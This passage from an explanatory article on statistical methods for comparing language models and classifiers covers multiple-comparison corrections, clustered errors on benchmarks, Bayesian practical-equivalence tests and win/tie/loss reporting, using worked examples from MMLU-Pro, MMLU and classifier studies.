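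The uncorrected rate is below 26.5% because the tests share models. If model A happens to do badly on these 400 questions, it looks worse than B, C and D all at once, so false positives tend to come together. Suppose that every model's scores have variance σ² and that the scores of any two models have correlation ρ. Then, for a single question,

variance of (A − B) = 2σ²(1 − ρ)

covariance of (A − B) and (A − C) = σ²(1 − ρ)

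The correlation between two comparisons that share a model is therefore one half, whatever ρ is. Comparisons with no model in common, such as A − B and C − D, are uncorrelated.

Asking every model the same questions shrinks the standard errors through pairing, but it also makes the tests more dependent on each other when some of the models are similar. Three of the six models in the MMLU-Pro example are versions of Mistral 7B, and a batch of questions that happens to suit one of them probably suits the others too, so their leads over a Yi model would rise together.

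The table shows only the effect of comparisons sharing models, assuming all models are equally good and equally correlated. The fourth column is the actual chance of at least one false positive without correction. Tukey's test, in the last column, accounts for the shared models exactly by using the distribution of the gap between the best and worst of K averages.

| Models | Pairs | False positive, if tests were independent | False positive, actual | Bonferroni critical value | Tukey critical value |
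|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 26% | 20% | 2.64 | 2.57 |
| 6 | 15 | 54% | 37% | 2.94 | 2.85 |
| 9 | 36 | 84% | 57% | 3.20 | 3.10 |
| 20 | 190 | over 99% | 92% | 3.65 | 3.54 |

Allowing for the overlap hardly lowers the critical value. With nine models, Tukey's test needs only about 5% fewer questions than Bonferroni for the same chance of detecting a difference. The reduction is larger when the tests nearly duplicate each other. Clarke, Romano and Wolf (2020), in *The Romano–Wolf multiple-hypothesis correction in Stata*, calculated the p-value threshold that keeps the family-wise error rate at 5% for 100 equally correlated one-sided tests. The threshold is 0.0005 at zero correlation, the same as Bonferroni's, and rises to 0.0012 at a correlation of 0.5 and 0.0089 at 0.9.

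### Questions that come in groups

Many benchmarks ask several questions about one passage, or translate one problem into several languages. A model that misreads the passage may get all the questions about it wrong, so treating each question as an independent sample creates the same problem as counting one phrase pair 144 times in the Equity Evaluation Corpus.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) measured the effect of clustering for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. The clustered standard error accounts for how much the scores within each group vary together.

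| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Clustered error divided by ordinary error |
|---|---|---|---|
| RACE-H, reading comprehension | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 |
| MGSM, translated maths problems | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 |
| DROP, reading comprehension | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 |

If every group has m questions and any two scores within a group have correlation r, the ratio is

√(1 + (m − 1) × r)

MGSM has ten questions per group, so its ratio of 1.88 corresponds to a within-group correlation of about 0.28. Mandujano Reyes simulated 250 groups at three levels of within-group dependence and found average ratios of 1.4, 1.6 and 2.1.

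A correction for multiple tests cannot make up for an error of this size. With 15 tests, the Bonferroni correction requires a difference of 2.94 standard errors. If the true standard error is 2.1 times the calculated one, that threshold is only 1.4 true standard errors, and an unbiased test exceeds it 16% of the time instead of 0.3%. The 15 corrected tests would then produce about 2.4 false positives on average, more than the 0.75 expected from uncorrected tests with the right standard error.

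These ratios all apply to the average score of a single model. The effect on a comparison between two models is usually smaller, because a passage that is hard for both lowers both scores and cancels out of the difference. The difference still reflects any tendency of one model to do better on particular passages, and Miller gives a clustered formula for differences that captures this.

The mixed model that Mandujano Reyes proposes gives each subject and each question its own baseline. These baselines cancel out when two language models are compared, as the template baselines do in Shrestha and colleagues' model. This is not a problem for claims about MMLU-Pro's 14 subjects, but for claims about other subjects, the mixed model would have to let each language model's advantage vary by subject.

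### Shaffer's procedure and the Romano–Wolf procedure

Holm's correction relaxes the threshold after each rejection. Shaffer's procedure relaxes it faster by using the logical relations between pairwise hypotheses. Suppose a researcher compares models A, B and C and has rejected the hypothesis that A equals B. Two hypotheses remain, so Holm's correction divides the 0.05 significance level by two. But if A and B differ, C can't equal both, so at most one of the remaining hypotheses is true and the researcher can test each at the full 0.05.

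Donoghue's *Implementing Shaffer's multiple comparison procedure for a large number of groups* gives an example with seven groups, which make 21 pairs. The smallest p-value is compared with α/21, as under Bonferroni. If groups 3 and 7 are found to differ, at most 15 null hypotheses can still be true, which happens if one of the two differs from the other six groups and those six are equal. The divisor therefore drops to 15. If groups 3 and 5 also differ, group 3 could still be the only group that differs from the rest, so the divisor stays at 15. If groups 1 and 4 differ instead, no single group can explain both results. At most 11 null hypotheses can then be true, with five equal groups (10 pairs) and two other equal groups (1 pair), so the divisor drops to 11. Holm's divisor at this point would be 19.

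The table applies this to the six models on MMLU-Pro. It uses the reported paired standard error of 1.28 points for every pair, so the p-values are approximate.

| Comparison | Gap, points | p-value | Holm threshold | Shaffer threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 over Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 5.3 | 0.00003 | 0.0033 | 0.0033 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 over Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 4.0 | 0.0018 | 0.0036 | 0.0050 |
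| Mistral-7B-v0.1 over Yi-6B | 3.8 | 0.0030 | 0.0038 | 0.0050 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 over Qwen1.5-7B-Chat | 3.6 | 0.0049 | 0.0042 | 0.0071 |
| Yi-6B-Chat over Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 3.3 | 0.0099 | 0.0045 | 0.0071 |

Mandujano Reyes reports that Holm's procedure stops after three rejections. Shaffer's procedure would probably also find the lead over Qwen1.5-7B-Chat significant. No single model appears in all three rejected comparisons, so at most seven of the 12 remaining hypotheses can be true. Shaffer's procedure has the same guarantee as Holm's and makes no assumption about how the tests depend on each other. However, it requires finding the largest possible number of true hypotheses at each step, which Donoghue calls daunting for more than ten groups without a special algorithm.

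The Romano–Wolf procedure uses the data to estimate how much the tests overlap. Romano and Wolf (2005), in *Stepwise Multiple Testing as Formalized Data Snooping*, developed it for economics. On a leaderboard it would work as follows:

1. Calculate the test statistic for each pair, which is the difference in average score divided by its standard error.
2. Draw a new sample of questions at random, with replacement, and keep every model's answers to each question together.
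3. Recalculate the difference for each pair, subtract the original difference, divide by the new standard error, and record the largest absolute value among all the pairs.
4. Repeat the second and third steps many times. The value that 5% of the recorded maximums exceed is the cutoff, and every pair whose original statistic is above it is significant.
5. Repeat the procedure with only the remaining pairs, which gives a lower cutoff, until no further pair is significant.

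Each new sample keeps the answers together, so it reproduces the dependence between the tests, and the cutoff falls if the tests overlap heavily. Clarke and colleagues note that the guarantee is asymptotic, meaning that it holds as the sample grows. It may therefore fail on a small test set.

### Eleven strategies compared

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, compared eleven strategies, including no correction, to choose the defaults for the Python package *evalstats*. The simulations covered 3 to 20 systems and 15 to 1,000 test items, with binary, continuous or five-point scores. The table shows the family-wise error rate and power of seven strategies, where power is the share of simulations in which the best system differed significantly from every other system.

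| Strategy | Error rate, right/wrong scores | Power, right/wrong scores | Error rate, continuous scores | Power, continuous scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 2.3% | 21.0% | 3.1% | 39.3% |
| Holm | 2.3% | 21.9% | 3.1% | 40.5% |
| Shaffer | 2.3% | 22.8% | 3.1% | 41.6% |
| Romano–Wolf | 3.5% | 22.8% | 4.0% | 41.5% |
| Westfall–Young | 4.6% | 22.9% | 4.9% | 41.6% |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | 2.5% | 26.0% | 3.5% | 45.5% |
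| Friedman–Nemenyi | 0.0% | 7.8% | 1.9% | 36.4% |

Bonferroni, Holm and Shaffer had identical error rates in Arawjo's simulations because all the simulated systems were equally good. In that case, a false positive occurs only if the smallest p-value passes the first threshold, which is the same for all three methods.

In this table, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the family-wise error rate only because no system differs from any other. Every significant result is then false, so limiting the false discovery rate to 5% also limits the family-wise error rate to 5%. When some systems do differ, the procedure has higher power but allows more false positives among the systems that don't. Arawjo includes it only for reference.

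The Friedman–Nemenyi test, which researchers have long used to compare classifiers over many data sets, ranks the systems on each item and compares their average ranks. It finds the best system far less often when each answer is scored only as right or wrong. Most systems then tie on most items, and the test's standard formula assumes few ties, so it probably overestimates the noise.

The choice among the other strategies has little effect on power. Shaffer's method adds about two percentage points over Bonferroni's, and Romano–Wolf adds no more than Shaffer's does. These small gains are consistent with the small difference between Tukey's and Bonferroni's critical values.

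Arawjo recommends Romano–Wolf for 30 or more items and Shaffer for fewer. Arawjo also recommends Shaffer when a study has to report the p-values of a particular pairwise test, or when any system has fewer than five of its rarer outcome, for example fewer than five wrong answers. On real benchmark data with three or five models, Romano–Wolf's error rate was 7.8% with 10 items and 2.5% with 30. Its average power on these data was 14.3%, against 15.1% for Shaffer. These averages include the small samples for which Arawjo advises against Romano–Wolf, but they give little reason to prefer it when Shaffer is available.

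### Three neighbouring ranks on a 2024 leaderboard

Some rankings come with no item-level data. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, a paper on another Python package, reanalysed the MMLU accuracies of nine models published in 2024, which range from 69.4% for Llama 3 8B to 89.9% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 14,042 questions. The nine models make 36 pairs, of which eight are neighbours in the ranking. Chandrahas applied Holm's correction to all 36 pairs, because a ranking implies a comparison of each, and found no significant difference in three of the eight neighbouring pairs.

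| Pair | Gap, points | Uncorrected p-value, recalculated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo over Llama 3 8B | 1.3 | 0.017 |
| Llama 3 70B over Nemotron-4 340B | 1.0 | 0.025 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet over GPT-4o | 0.8 | 0.029 |

The three p-values in the table come from an unpaired test on the published accuracies and are all below 0.05. With three hypotheses left, Holm's procedure requires the smallest p-value to be at most 0.05/3, or 0.0167. Chandrahas used a randomised test that gave a slightly larger value, about 0.022, so the procedure stopped there. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure would have counted all 36 differences as significant.

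Chandrahas could not pair the answers, since only each model's total accuracy is public, and points out that a paired test could separate more of the ranks but not fewer. A correlation of only 0.1 between two models' answers would be enough for all three pairs to pass Holm's correction. The paired standard error in the MMLU-Pro example implies a correlation of nearly 0.4, so a paired test would very probably have separated all nine ranks.

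That would not prove that the higher-ranked model is better. The 2024 source doesn't state whether one team ran all nine models in the same way, and a different prompt format could plausibly shift a score by a point.

Item-level scores allow much smaller benchmarks to separate models. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) compared nine leading models from mid-2026 task by task on 160 accounting tasks. The models met between 24.4% and 56.4% of the grading criteria, with Claude Fable 5 in first place. Of the 36 pairwise differences, 34 were significant with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, and the two exceptions were between neighbours in the ranking. Neighbours were four points apart on average, compared with 2.6 on MMLU. The procedure is also more lenient than Holm's, and on average one or two of the 34 results could be false.

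Two other features of the accounting benchmark matter more than the choice of correction. Its tasks come in groups of 16, and each group uses the files of one invented company. Benchek and colleagues calculated their confidence intervals by resampling individual tasks, which treats tasks about the same company as independent. If the differences between two models had a correlation of 0.1 within each company, the true standard error would be about 1.6 times as large as this method estimates.

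A language model also graded the answers. Arawjo shows that tests on such grades can produce many false positives even when the grader agrees closely with people, because the grader may favour one system. This risk seems small for the accounting grader, which agreed with the majority of three experts on 97.1% of 1,687 criteria. Benchek and colleagues also found no sign that it inflated any particular model's scores.

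### Wins, ties and losses on a leaderboard

On a benchmark with right and wrong answers, the sign counts for two models are the numbers of questions that only the first got right (wins), that both got right or both got wrong (ties), and that only the second got right (losses). The wins and losses are the discordant pairs in McNemar's test. The ties are not structural zeros, because either model could have answered differently.

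Mandujano Reyes doesn't report these counts, but they can be estimated roughly from the accuracies and the paired standard error. The table compares the top model, Mistral-7B-v0.1, with the other five. The counts for the two Instruct models are the least certain, because models from the same family probably agree more often than other models do.

| Mistral-7B-v0.1 against | Gap, points | Wins | Ties | Losses | Share of discordant questions won |
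|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 1.3 | 193 | 1,130 | 174 | 53% |
| Yi-6B-Chat | 2.0 | 199 | 1,129 | 169 | 54% |
| Qwen1.5-7B-Chat | 3.6 | 212 | 1,128 | 157 | 57% |
| Yi-6B | 3.8 | 213 | 1,128 | 156 | 58% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 5.3 | 225 | 1,126 | 146 | 61% |

The top model's lead over the last-placed model is significant under every correction, with a p-value of about 0.00003. But the last-placed model correctly answered about 146 questions that the top model got wrong, and a developer choosing between them for a particular task would have good reason to look at those questions. The ties are mostly questions that both models got wrong, about 915 compared with about 211 that both got right.

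Total accuracies alone don't determine these counts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's lead of 0.8 points over GPT-4o on MMLU amounts to about 112 questions. Claude could have won 112 questions and lost none, in which case the lead would be more than ten standard errors from zero and replacing GPT-4o with Claude would add no new errors. Or it could have won 1,531 and lost 1,418, in which case the lead would be about two standard errors from zero and the two models would never have failed on the same question.

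Miller recommends that authors publish the difference, its standard error and the correlation between the two models' scores for each pair. For right-or-wrong scores, this is enough to recover the counts. If the accuracies are p and q and the correlation is r, the share of questions that both models got right is

p × q + r × √(p(1 − p) × q(1 − q))

Subtracting this share from p gives the share of wins, and subtracting it from q gives the share of losses. Printing the counts would save readers the calculation. On a leaderboard of nine models, the counts for the eight neighbouring pairs would fit beside the ranking, and those for all 36 pairs would fit in an appendix.

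## Classifiers on many data sets: wins, ties, losses and practical equivalence

On a leaderboard, each question is a sample, so even a small benchmark has hundreds of them. Researchers who propose a new learning algorithm usually want to claim that it beats older algorithms on data sets in general. For that claim, each data set is one sample, however many rows it has. The studies in this section use between 14 and 142 data sets.

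### Four versions of a decision-tree program

As an example, Demšar compares C4.5, a program that builds decision trees, with and without tuning on 14 data sets. The score is the AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Tuning the minimum number of training examples per leaf raised the AUC on ten data sets, lowered it on two and left it unchanged on two. On one of the unchanged data sets, both versions had a perfect score.

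Demšar splits the two ties evenly, which gives 11 wins out of 14. This is significant at 0.05 according to his table of critical values for the sign test, but the exact two-sided p-value is 0.057, so the table is slightly too lenient here. Dropping the ties leaves 10 wins out of 12 and a p-value of 0.039. The Wilcoxon test gives a clearer result (rank sums of 93 and 12, p about 0.01) because both losses are small.

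For more than two algorithms, Demšar recommends the Friedman test. The researcher ranks the algorithms on each data set, with 1 for the best, and averages the ranks. With k algorithms, N data sets and average ranks R, the statistic is

χ² = 12N / (k(k + 1)) × [sum of R² − k(k + 1)²/4]

The average ranks are 3.143 for the original program, 2.000 with the leaf setting tuned, 2.893 with a pruning setting tuned and 1.964 with both tuned. The statistic is 9.28, which Demšar converts to a less conservative one of 3.69. This exceeds the critical value of 2.85, so the four versions do not all perform equally.

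A post-hoc test then looks for the pairs that differ. In the Nemenyi test, two average ranks must differ by at least

critical difference = q × √(k(k + 1) / (6N))

For four algorithms q is 2.569, the same critical value as in Tukey's test, and the critical difference is 1.25. The largest gap between two versions is 1.18, so no pair differs significantly, even though the Friedman test found a difference among the four. With the same average ranks on sixteen data sets, the largest gap would have been significant.

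Testing only whether tuning improves on the original program takes three comparisons instead of six. With a Bonferroni correction for three, the critical difference is 1.16, and tuning both settings is a significant improvement. With Holm's correction, tuning the leaf setting alone is also a significant improvement, since the p-values of 0.016 for both settings and 0.019 for the leaf setting are below their thresholds of 0.017 and 0.025. Demšar therefore advises against testing all pairs when the question is whether a new method beats the existing ones.

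He also warns against testing each data set separately and counting only the significant wins and losses, a practice he found in 4% to 16% of the relevant papers each year at a leading machine-learning conference between 1999 and 2003. If algorithm A beat algorithm B on all 1,000 data sets, but never significantly, the count of significant wins would be zero, even though 1,000 wins in a row would be very unlikely by chance.

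### Stronger corrections on 30 data sets

Like Bonferroni, the Nemenyi test divides the significance level by the number of pairs. *An Extension on "Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets"* (García and Herrera, 2008) compared it with three stepwise procedures on five classifiers and 30 data sets. All four procedures found three of the ten pairs significant. The table shows the next five pairs with their adjusted p-values, which can be compared directly with 0.05.

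| Pair | Raw p-value | Nemenyi | Holm | Shaffer | Bergmann–Hommel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4.5 over nearest neighbour | 0.0048 | 0.049 | 0.034 | 0.029 | 0.029 |
| Nearest neighbour over kernel classifier | 0.0080 | 0.080 | 0.048 | 0.048 | 0.032 |
| Naive Bayes over nearest neighbour | 0.0101 | 0.101 | 0.051 | 0.048 | 0.032 |
| C4.5 over CN2 | 0.0128 | 0.128 | 0.051 | 0.051 | 0.038 |
| Naive Bayes over CN2 | 0.0247 | 0.247 | 0.074 | 0.074 | 0.038 |

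In total, Nemenyi finds four significant pairs, Holm five, Shaffer six and Bergmann–Hommel eight.

The Bergmann–Hommel procedure extends the logic of Shaffer's procedure. No classifier can equal two others that differ, so only 51 of the 1,023 non-empty subsets of the ten hypotheses could be the complete set of true hypotheses. For each of these 51 subsets, the researcher multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of hypotheses in the subset. If the result is above 0.05, she keeps every hypothesis in that subset. She then rejects the hypotheses she has not kept from any subset.

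The comparison of naive Bayes with CN2 has a raw p-value of 0.0247. Of all the sets of hypotheses that contain this pair, the one closest to being retained treats C4.5, naive Bayes and CN2 as equal. Its smallest p-value is 0.0128, and 3 × 0.0128 = 0.038 is below 0.05, so the researcher rejects the hypothesis that naive Bayes and CN2 are equal. Shaffer's procedure stops one step before testing this pair, because at that step it must allow for four true hypotheses, and 4 × 0.0128 = 0.051 is above 0.05.

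The number of hypothesis sets that the Bergmann–Hommel procedure must check grows quickly, to 876 for seven classifiers and 21,146 for nine. García and Herrera advise against the Nemenyi test because it misses obvious differences. They recommend Shaffer's procedure, and Bergmann–Hommel only when the classifiers perform similarly.

Papers still vary in the tests and corrections they use. *Actionable Counterfactual Explanations Using Bayesian Networks and Path Planning* (2025) uses the Bergmann–Hommel correction for 21 pairs of algorithms. *TabArena* (2025), a benchmark for tabular data, uses the Friedman and Nemenyi tests. *Adapting Linear-Time Architectures for Tabular In-Context Learning* (2026) runs a Wilcoxon test on each pair and applies Holm's correction.

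### Twenty-seven methods, 142 data sets and 351 pairs

*Beyond IID* (2026) extends TabArena to harder kinds of data and compares 11 models on 142 data sets. Eight of the models also appear in a tuned version and as an ensemble of several tuned models, which makes 27 methods and 351 pairs. The Friedman statistic is 1,374.9, with a p-value below 10⁻²⁷³.

The paper then reports that 260 of the 351 Wilcoxon tests, or 74.6%, remain significant after Holm's correction. These figures do not match, since 260/351 is 74.1% and 74.6% would be 262 pairs. The paper's subset percentages all match their counts, so one of the two numbers is probably an error. The difference of two pairs is too small to matter.

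The subsets are more informative. In the temporal subset, the test rows are later in time than the training rows. In the grouped subset, the test rows come from groups, such as hospitals, that the training rows don't include.

| Subset | Data sets | Significant pairs out of 351 |
|---|---|---|
| Random test rows | 103 | 265 |
| Temporal | 21 | 154 |
| Grouped | 18 | 18 |
| With text columns | 16 | 85 |

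Holm's first threshold for 351 pairs is 0.05/351, or 0.00014. With 13 data sets or fewer, the exact Wilcoxon test cannot produce a p-value that small, even if one method wins on all of them. With 18, a pair meets the threshold only if the ranks on the losing side add up to at most 6 out of 171. But sample size is only part of the explanation, because the 16 data sets with text columns have 85 significant pairs. The methods' relative performance probably varies more among the grouped data sets.

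The full benchmark also has slightly fewer significant pairs than the 103 data sets with random test rows, although it has 39 more data sets. Different methods lead on different kinds of data, so combining all the data sets makes some differences between methods less consistent.

All 16 tests of whether tuning and ensembling help were significant after Holm's correction, with adjusted p-values below 0.001. The error in these tests runs from 0 for the best method on a data set to 1 for the worst. On this scale, ensembling lowered the average error of CatBoost, a widely used method based on decision trees, only from 0.174 to 0.167. It also made CatBoost's predictions take more than five times as long.

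*Beyond IID* also reports rank-biserial correlations, which can rank two effects in the opposite order from their average sizes. For TabM, a neural network, tuning lowered the average error by 0.048 and ensembling lowered it by another 0.016, but the correlation is 0.46 for tuning and 0.79 for ensembling. Ensembling helped more consistently, on nearly every data set, but by less on average.

### Three probabilities instead of one p-value

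Benavoli and colleagues, including Demšar, argue that researchers should stop using these tests to compare classifiers. Their main data are the accuracies of five classifiers on 54 data sets. They measured each accuracy with ten runs of ten-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into ten parts and tests on each part after training on the other nine.

One of their examples compares naive Bayes with AODE, a refinement of it, on a hepatitis data set. The p-value is 0.077 with 15 of the 100 cross-validation results and 0.048 with all 100, so a difference of less than one percentage point becomes significant. Two other data sets have similar p-values, 0.622 and 0.598. Nearly all the differences on one are within a percentage point, which suggests that the classifiers are equivalent, but those on the other are too spread out to tell whether they are.

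(The 100 results overlap in their training data, so they are not independent. On one data set, an ordinary paired t-test would give t = −12.3, and a version that allows for the overlap gives −3.5. Benavoli and colleagues use the second kind throughout.)

Their alternative begins with a region of practical equivalence, which they set at one percentage point of accuracy in either direction. A Bayesian analysis then combines the data with a prior, a distribution describing what the analyst assumes before seeing the data. It gives the probability of each of three outcomes: the first classifier is better by more than a point, the two are within a point of each other, or the second is better by more than a point.

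Five classifiers form ten pairs, which gives 540 comparisons across 54 data sets. Benavoli and colleagues reached a decision when one of the three probabilities exceeded 0.95.

| Result of the ordinary test | Practically different | Practically equivalent | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant (199) | 142 | 6 | 51 |
| Not significant (341) | 0 | 74 | 267 |

Only 22% of the nonsignificant results turned out to be equivalences. For the other 78%, the data did not settle the matter.

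### J48 and J48 grafted

The most striking case is J48, a version of C4.5, against J48 grafted, which adds branches to the finished tree. Across the 54 data sets, the Wilcoxon p-value is below 0.0005, which is still significant after a Bonferroni correction for ten pairs (threshold 0.005). But the probability that the two classifiers are practically equivalent is 1.000.

| Pair | Wilcoxon p-value | First better | Equivalent | Second better |
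|---|---|---|---|---|
| J48 and J48 grafted | below 0.0005 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Naive Bayes and AODE | 0.000001 | 0.000 | 0.103 | 0.897 |
| AODE and hidden naive Bayes | 0.654 | 0.001 | 0.956 | 0.042 |
| Hidden naive Bayes and J48 | 0.067 | 0.966 | 0.015 | 0.019 |

Grafting changes accuracy very little, but consistently enough for the Wilcoxon test to detect. On individual data sets, only one of the 54 comparisons shows a practical difference between the two trees.

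The table's last row shows the opposite mismatch. Hidden naive Bayes, another refinement of naive Bayes, does not beat J48 significantly (p = 0.067), but the probability that it is better by more than a point is 0.966. A correction for multiple tests would have moved this result further from significance and not changed the J48 result.

### Twenty differences with and without a tolerance

Sign counts come close to answering the question that Benavoli and colleagues ask, but they ignore the size of each difference. Suppose that classifier A's accuracy minus classifier B's, in percentage points, is as follows on 20 data sets:

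+0.1, +0.1, +0.2, +0.2, +0.2, +0.3, +0.3, +0.4, +0.4, +0.5, +0.6, +0.7, +0.8, +1.4, +2.1, 0, −0.1, −0.2, −0.3, −1.6

The differences are positive on 15 data sets, zero on 1 and negative on 4, and a sign test that leaves out the zero gives p = 0.019. The counts change if differences too small to matter are also counted as zero.

| Tolerance, points | A better | Equivalent | B better |
|---|---|---|---|
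| 0 | 15 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.25 | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 14 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 17 | 1 |

With a tolerance of one point, the classifiers are equivalent on 17 of the 20 data sets. A reader can recount in this way only if the authors publish the difference for each data set, not just the sign counts.

The Bayesian sign test by Benavoli and colleagues uses these counts to estimate the shares of all possible data sets on which A is better, the two are equivalent, or B is better. It describes the unknown shares with a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution for shares that add up to one. The parameters are the three counts, and Benavoli and colleagues add half a data set to the count of equivalent data sets as a prior. For the last row of the table, the parameters are 2, 17.5 and 1, so the expected share of equivalent data sets is 17.5/20.5, or 85%. The probability that equivalence has the largest share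 is above 99.9%. With no tolerance, the probability that "A better" has the largest share is 99.6%.

The 1.000 for J48 comes from a signed-rank version of this test, which also partly accounts for the size of each difference. It averages the differences for every pair of data sets, including each data set paired with itself, and checks whether each average is within the tolerance. The invented set has 400 such pairs, counting both orders. With a tolerance of one point, 36 favour A, 363 are equivalent and one favours B. The test then repeats the count 150,000 times with random weights on the data sets, and reports how often each outcome has the largest share. A probability of 1.000 therefore means that equivalence is almost certainly the most common outcome, but the two trees may still differ by more than a point on some data sets.

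### Choosing the tolerance and the prior

In the invented example, the conclusion depends on the chosen tolerance. Benavoli and colleagues call one percentage point reasonable for classification but accept that other fields may need a different value. Even within classification, a drop in accuracy from 99% to 98% doubles the number of errors, while a drop from 60% to 59% raises it by 2.5%. Researchers should choose the tolerance before seeing the results, based on how the classifier will be used.

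Some studies set the tolerance on an effect size rather than in accuracy points. *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (2026) applies Holm's correction to Wilcoxon tests and counts a difference as real only if Cliff's delta, which measures how often one method outperforms the other, is more than negligible. Cliff's delta has no units, so the cutoff doesn't show how large the difference in accuracy is.

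The prior matters less in these data. When Benavoli and colleagues moved it from the middle to each extreme, most probabilities changed by no more than a few hundredths. But the probability that hidden naive Bayes beats J48 grafted ranged from 0.944 to 0.961, so whether it passes a 0.95 threshold depends on the prior.

The choice of statistical model made a larger difference. Benavoli and colleagues also fitted a hierarchical model, which they prefer because it uses information about how much the results vary within each data set. The signed-rank version gives a probability of 0.911 that AODE is practically better than J48. The hierarchical model gives 0.46, and a probability of 0.51 that the two are practically equivalent.

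Benavoli and colleagues don't correct for the ten pairs. They argue that the tolerance already reduces false alarms and, like Perneger, object that a correction depends on which other comparisons the analyst makes. A tolerance prevents tiny differences from counting when there is plenty of data, but with few data sets chance can still produce a gap of more than a point, and an analyst who searches hundreds of pairs will find some such gaps.

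### Two one-sided tests

An analyst who prefers p-values can also test for equivalence. She runs two one-sided tests at 0.05, one of the null hypothesis that A's average advantage is one point or more, and one of the null hypothesis that B's is. If she rejects both, she concludes that the average difference is less than one point. The tests need no correction for multiple testing, because she must reject both hypotheses to claim equivalence.

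This is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies inside the tolerance. In the invented set, the mean difference is 0.31 points and the standard error is 0.16, so the interval runs from 0.03 to 0.58. The classifiers are equivalent with a tolerance of one point but not half a point.

Claims of equivalence need correction for multiple tests just as claims of difference do. With ten pairs of classifiers, a Bonferroni correction widens the interval to [−0.15, 0.76], still within one point of zero. Unlike the Bayesian signed-rank test, this procedure tests the average difference, so large gains and losses on a few data sets can cancel out.

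### A matrix of wins, ties and losses

Ismail-Fawaz, Dempster and colleagues (2023), in *An Approach to Multiple Comparison Benchmark Evaluations that is Stable Under Manipulation*, propose a table with one cell for each pair of methods. Each cell contains the mean difference, the number of wins, ties and losses, and an uncorrected Wilcoxon p-value. Their example has five classifiers for time series, tested on 108 data sets. These are five of the ten pairs:

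| Pair | Mean difference, points | Wins | Ties | Losses | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiROCKET over H-InceptionTime | 1.27 | 60 | 12 | 36 | 0.0149 |
| MultiROCKET over ROCKET | 1.19 | 63 | 10 | 35 | 0.0023 |
| ROCKET over InceptionTime | 0.41 | 58 | 7 | 43 | 0.1549 |
| H-InceptionTime over InceptionTime | 0.33 | 51 | 21 | 36 | 0.0489 |
| ROCKET over H-InceptionTime | 0.08 | 51 | 8 | 49 | 0.7452 |

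H-InceptionTime's lead over InceptionTime is significant before correction for multiple tests, but ROCKET's slightly larger lead over the same model is not. H-InceptionTime is a modified InceptionTime, so the two probably perform similarly on most data sets. That would explain their 21 ties and make a small lead easier to detect. The Bayesian signed-rank test gives a 77.7% probability that ROCKET is meaningfully better than InceptionTime and a 17.3% probability that the two are practically equivalent.

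Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues leave out corrections for the same reason. In their results, MultiROCKET has 60 wins, 12 ties and 36 losses against H-InceptionTime, with a p-value of 0.0149. With all ten pairs, Holm's procedure compares this p-value with 0.05/4, or 0.0125, and the difference is not significant. Without InceptionTime, the threshold would have been 0.05/2, or 0.025, and the same difference would have been significant.

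Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues also took four classifiers and added every possible set of four others from a pool of 19. The 3,876 combinations produced four different patterns of significance among the original four classifiers, and the most common pattern appeared in 48% of the combinations. They point out that someone who wants to show that a new algorithm is "not significantly" worse than the best one could add methods until the difference is no longer significant.

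An added method has this effect when it performs similarly to some of the others, because its larger p-values remain in the list. But leaving out ResNet, which lost clearly to the other four methods, would not change the other results in the example above. Holm's procedure rejects the four hypotheses involving ResNet first, and the thresholds for the rest are the same as they would be without it.

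Average ranks have a similar problem even without a correction. Suppose A beats B on two data sets and B beats A on a third. A's average rank is 1.33 and B's is 1.67. Now add two methods that finish behind both on the first two data sets and between them on the third. A's average rank becomes 2.0 and B's stays at 1.67, so B moves ahead although the results of A and B are unchanged. The Nemenyi test and the procedures in García and Herrera's example all start from average ranks.

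The error scale in *Beyond IID* also depends on the other methods. If three methods have errors of 10%, 12% and 20% on a data set, their scaled errors are 0, 0.2 and 1. Adding a method with an error of 60% shrinks the scaled gap between the best two from 0.2 to 0.04. That changes how much this data set counts in a Wilcoxon test of those two, but it cannot change which of them wins on any one test split.

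The proposed matrix avoids all three problems because each cell uses only the raw accuracies of two methods. However, it does not limit false positives across the whole table. By default, the software prints cells with a p-value below 0.05 in bold. In a matrix of 351 pairs with no real differences, about 18 would be bold on average. Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues ask readers to treat the p-value as a description of these data sets, partly because researchers often choose and tune their methods on the same benchmark. This is reasonable for a reader who looks up one pair chosen in advance. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' rule, anyone who scans the matrix for bold cells needs to correct for all the pairs in it.
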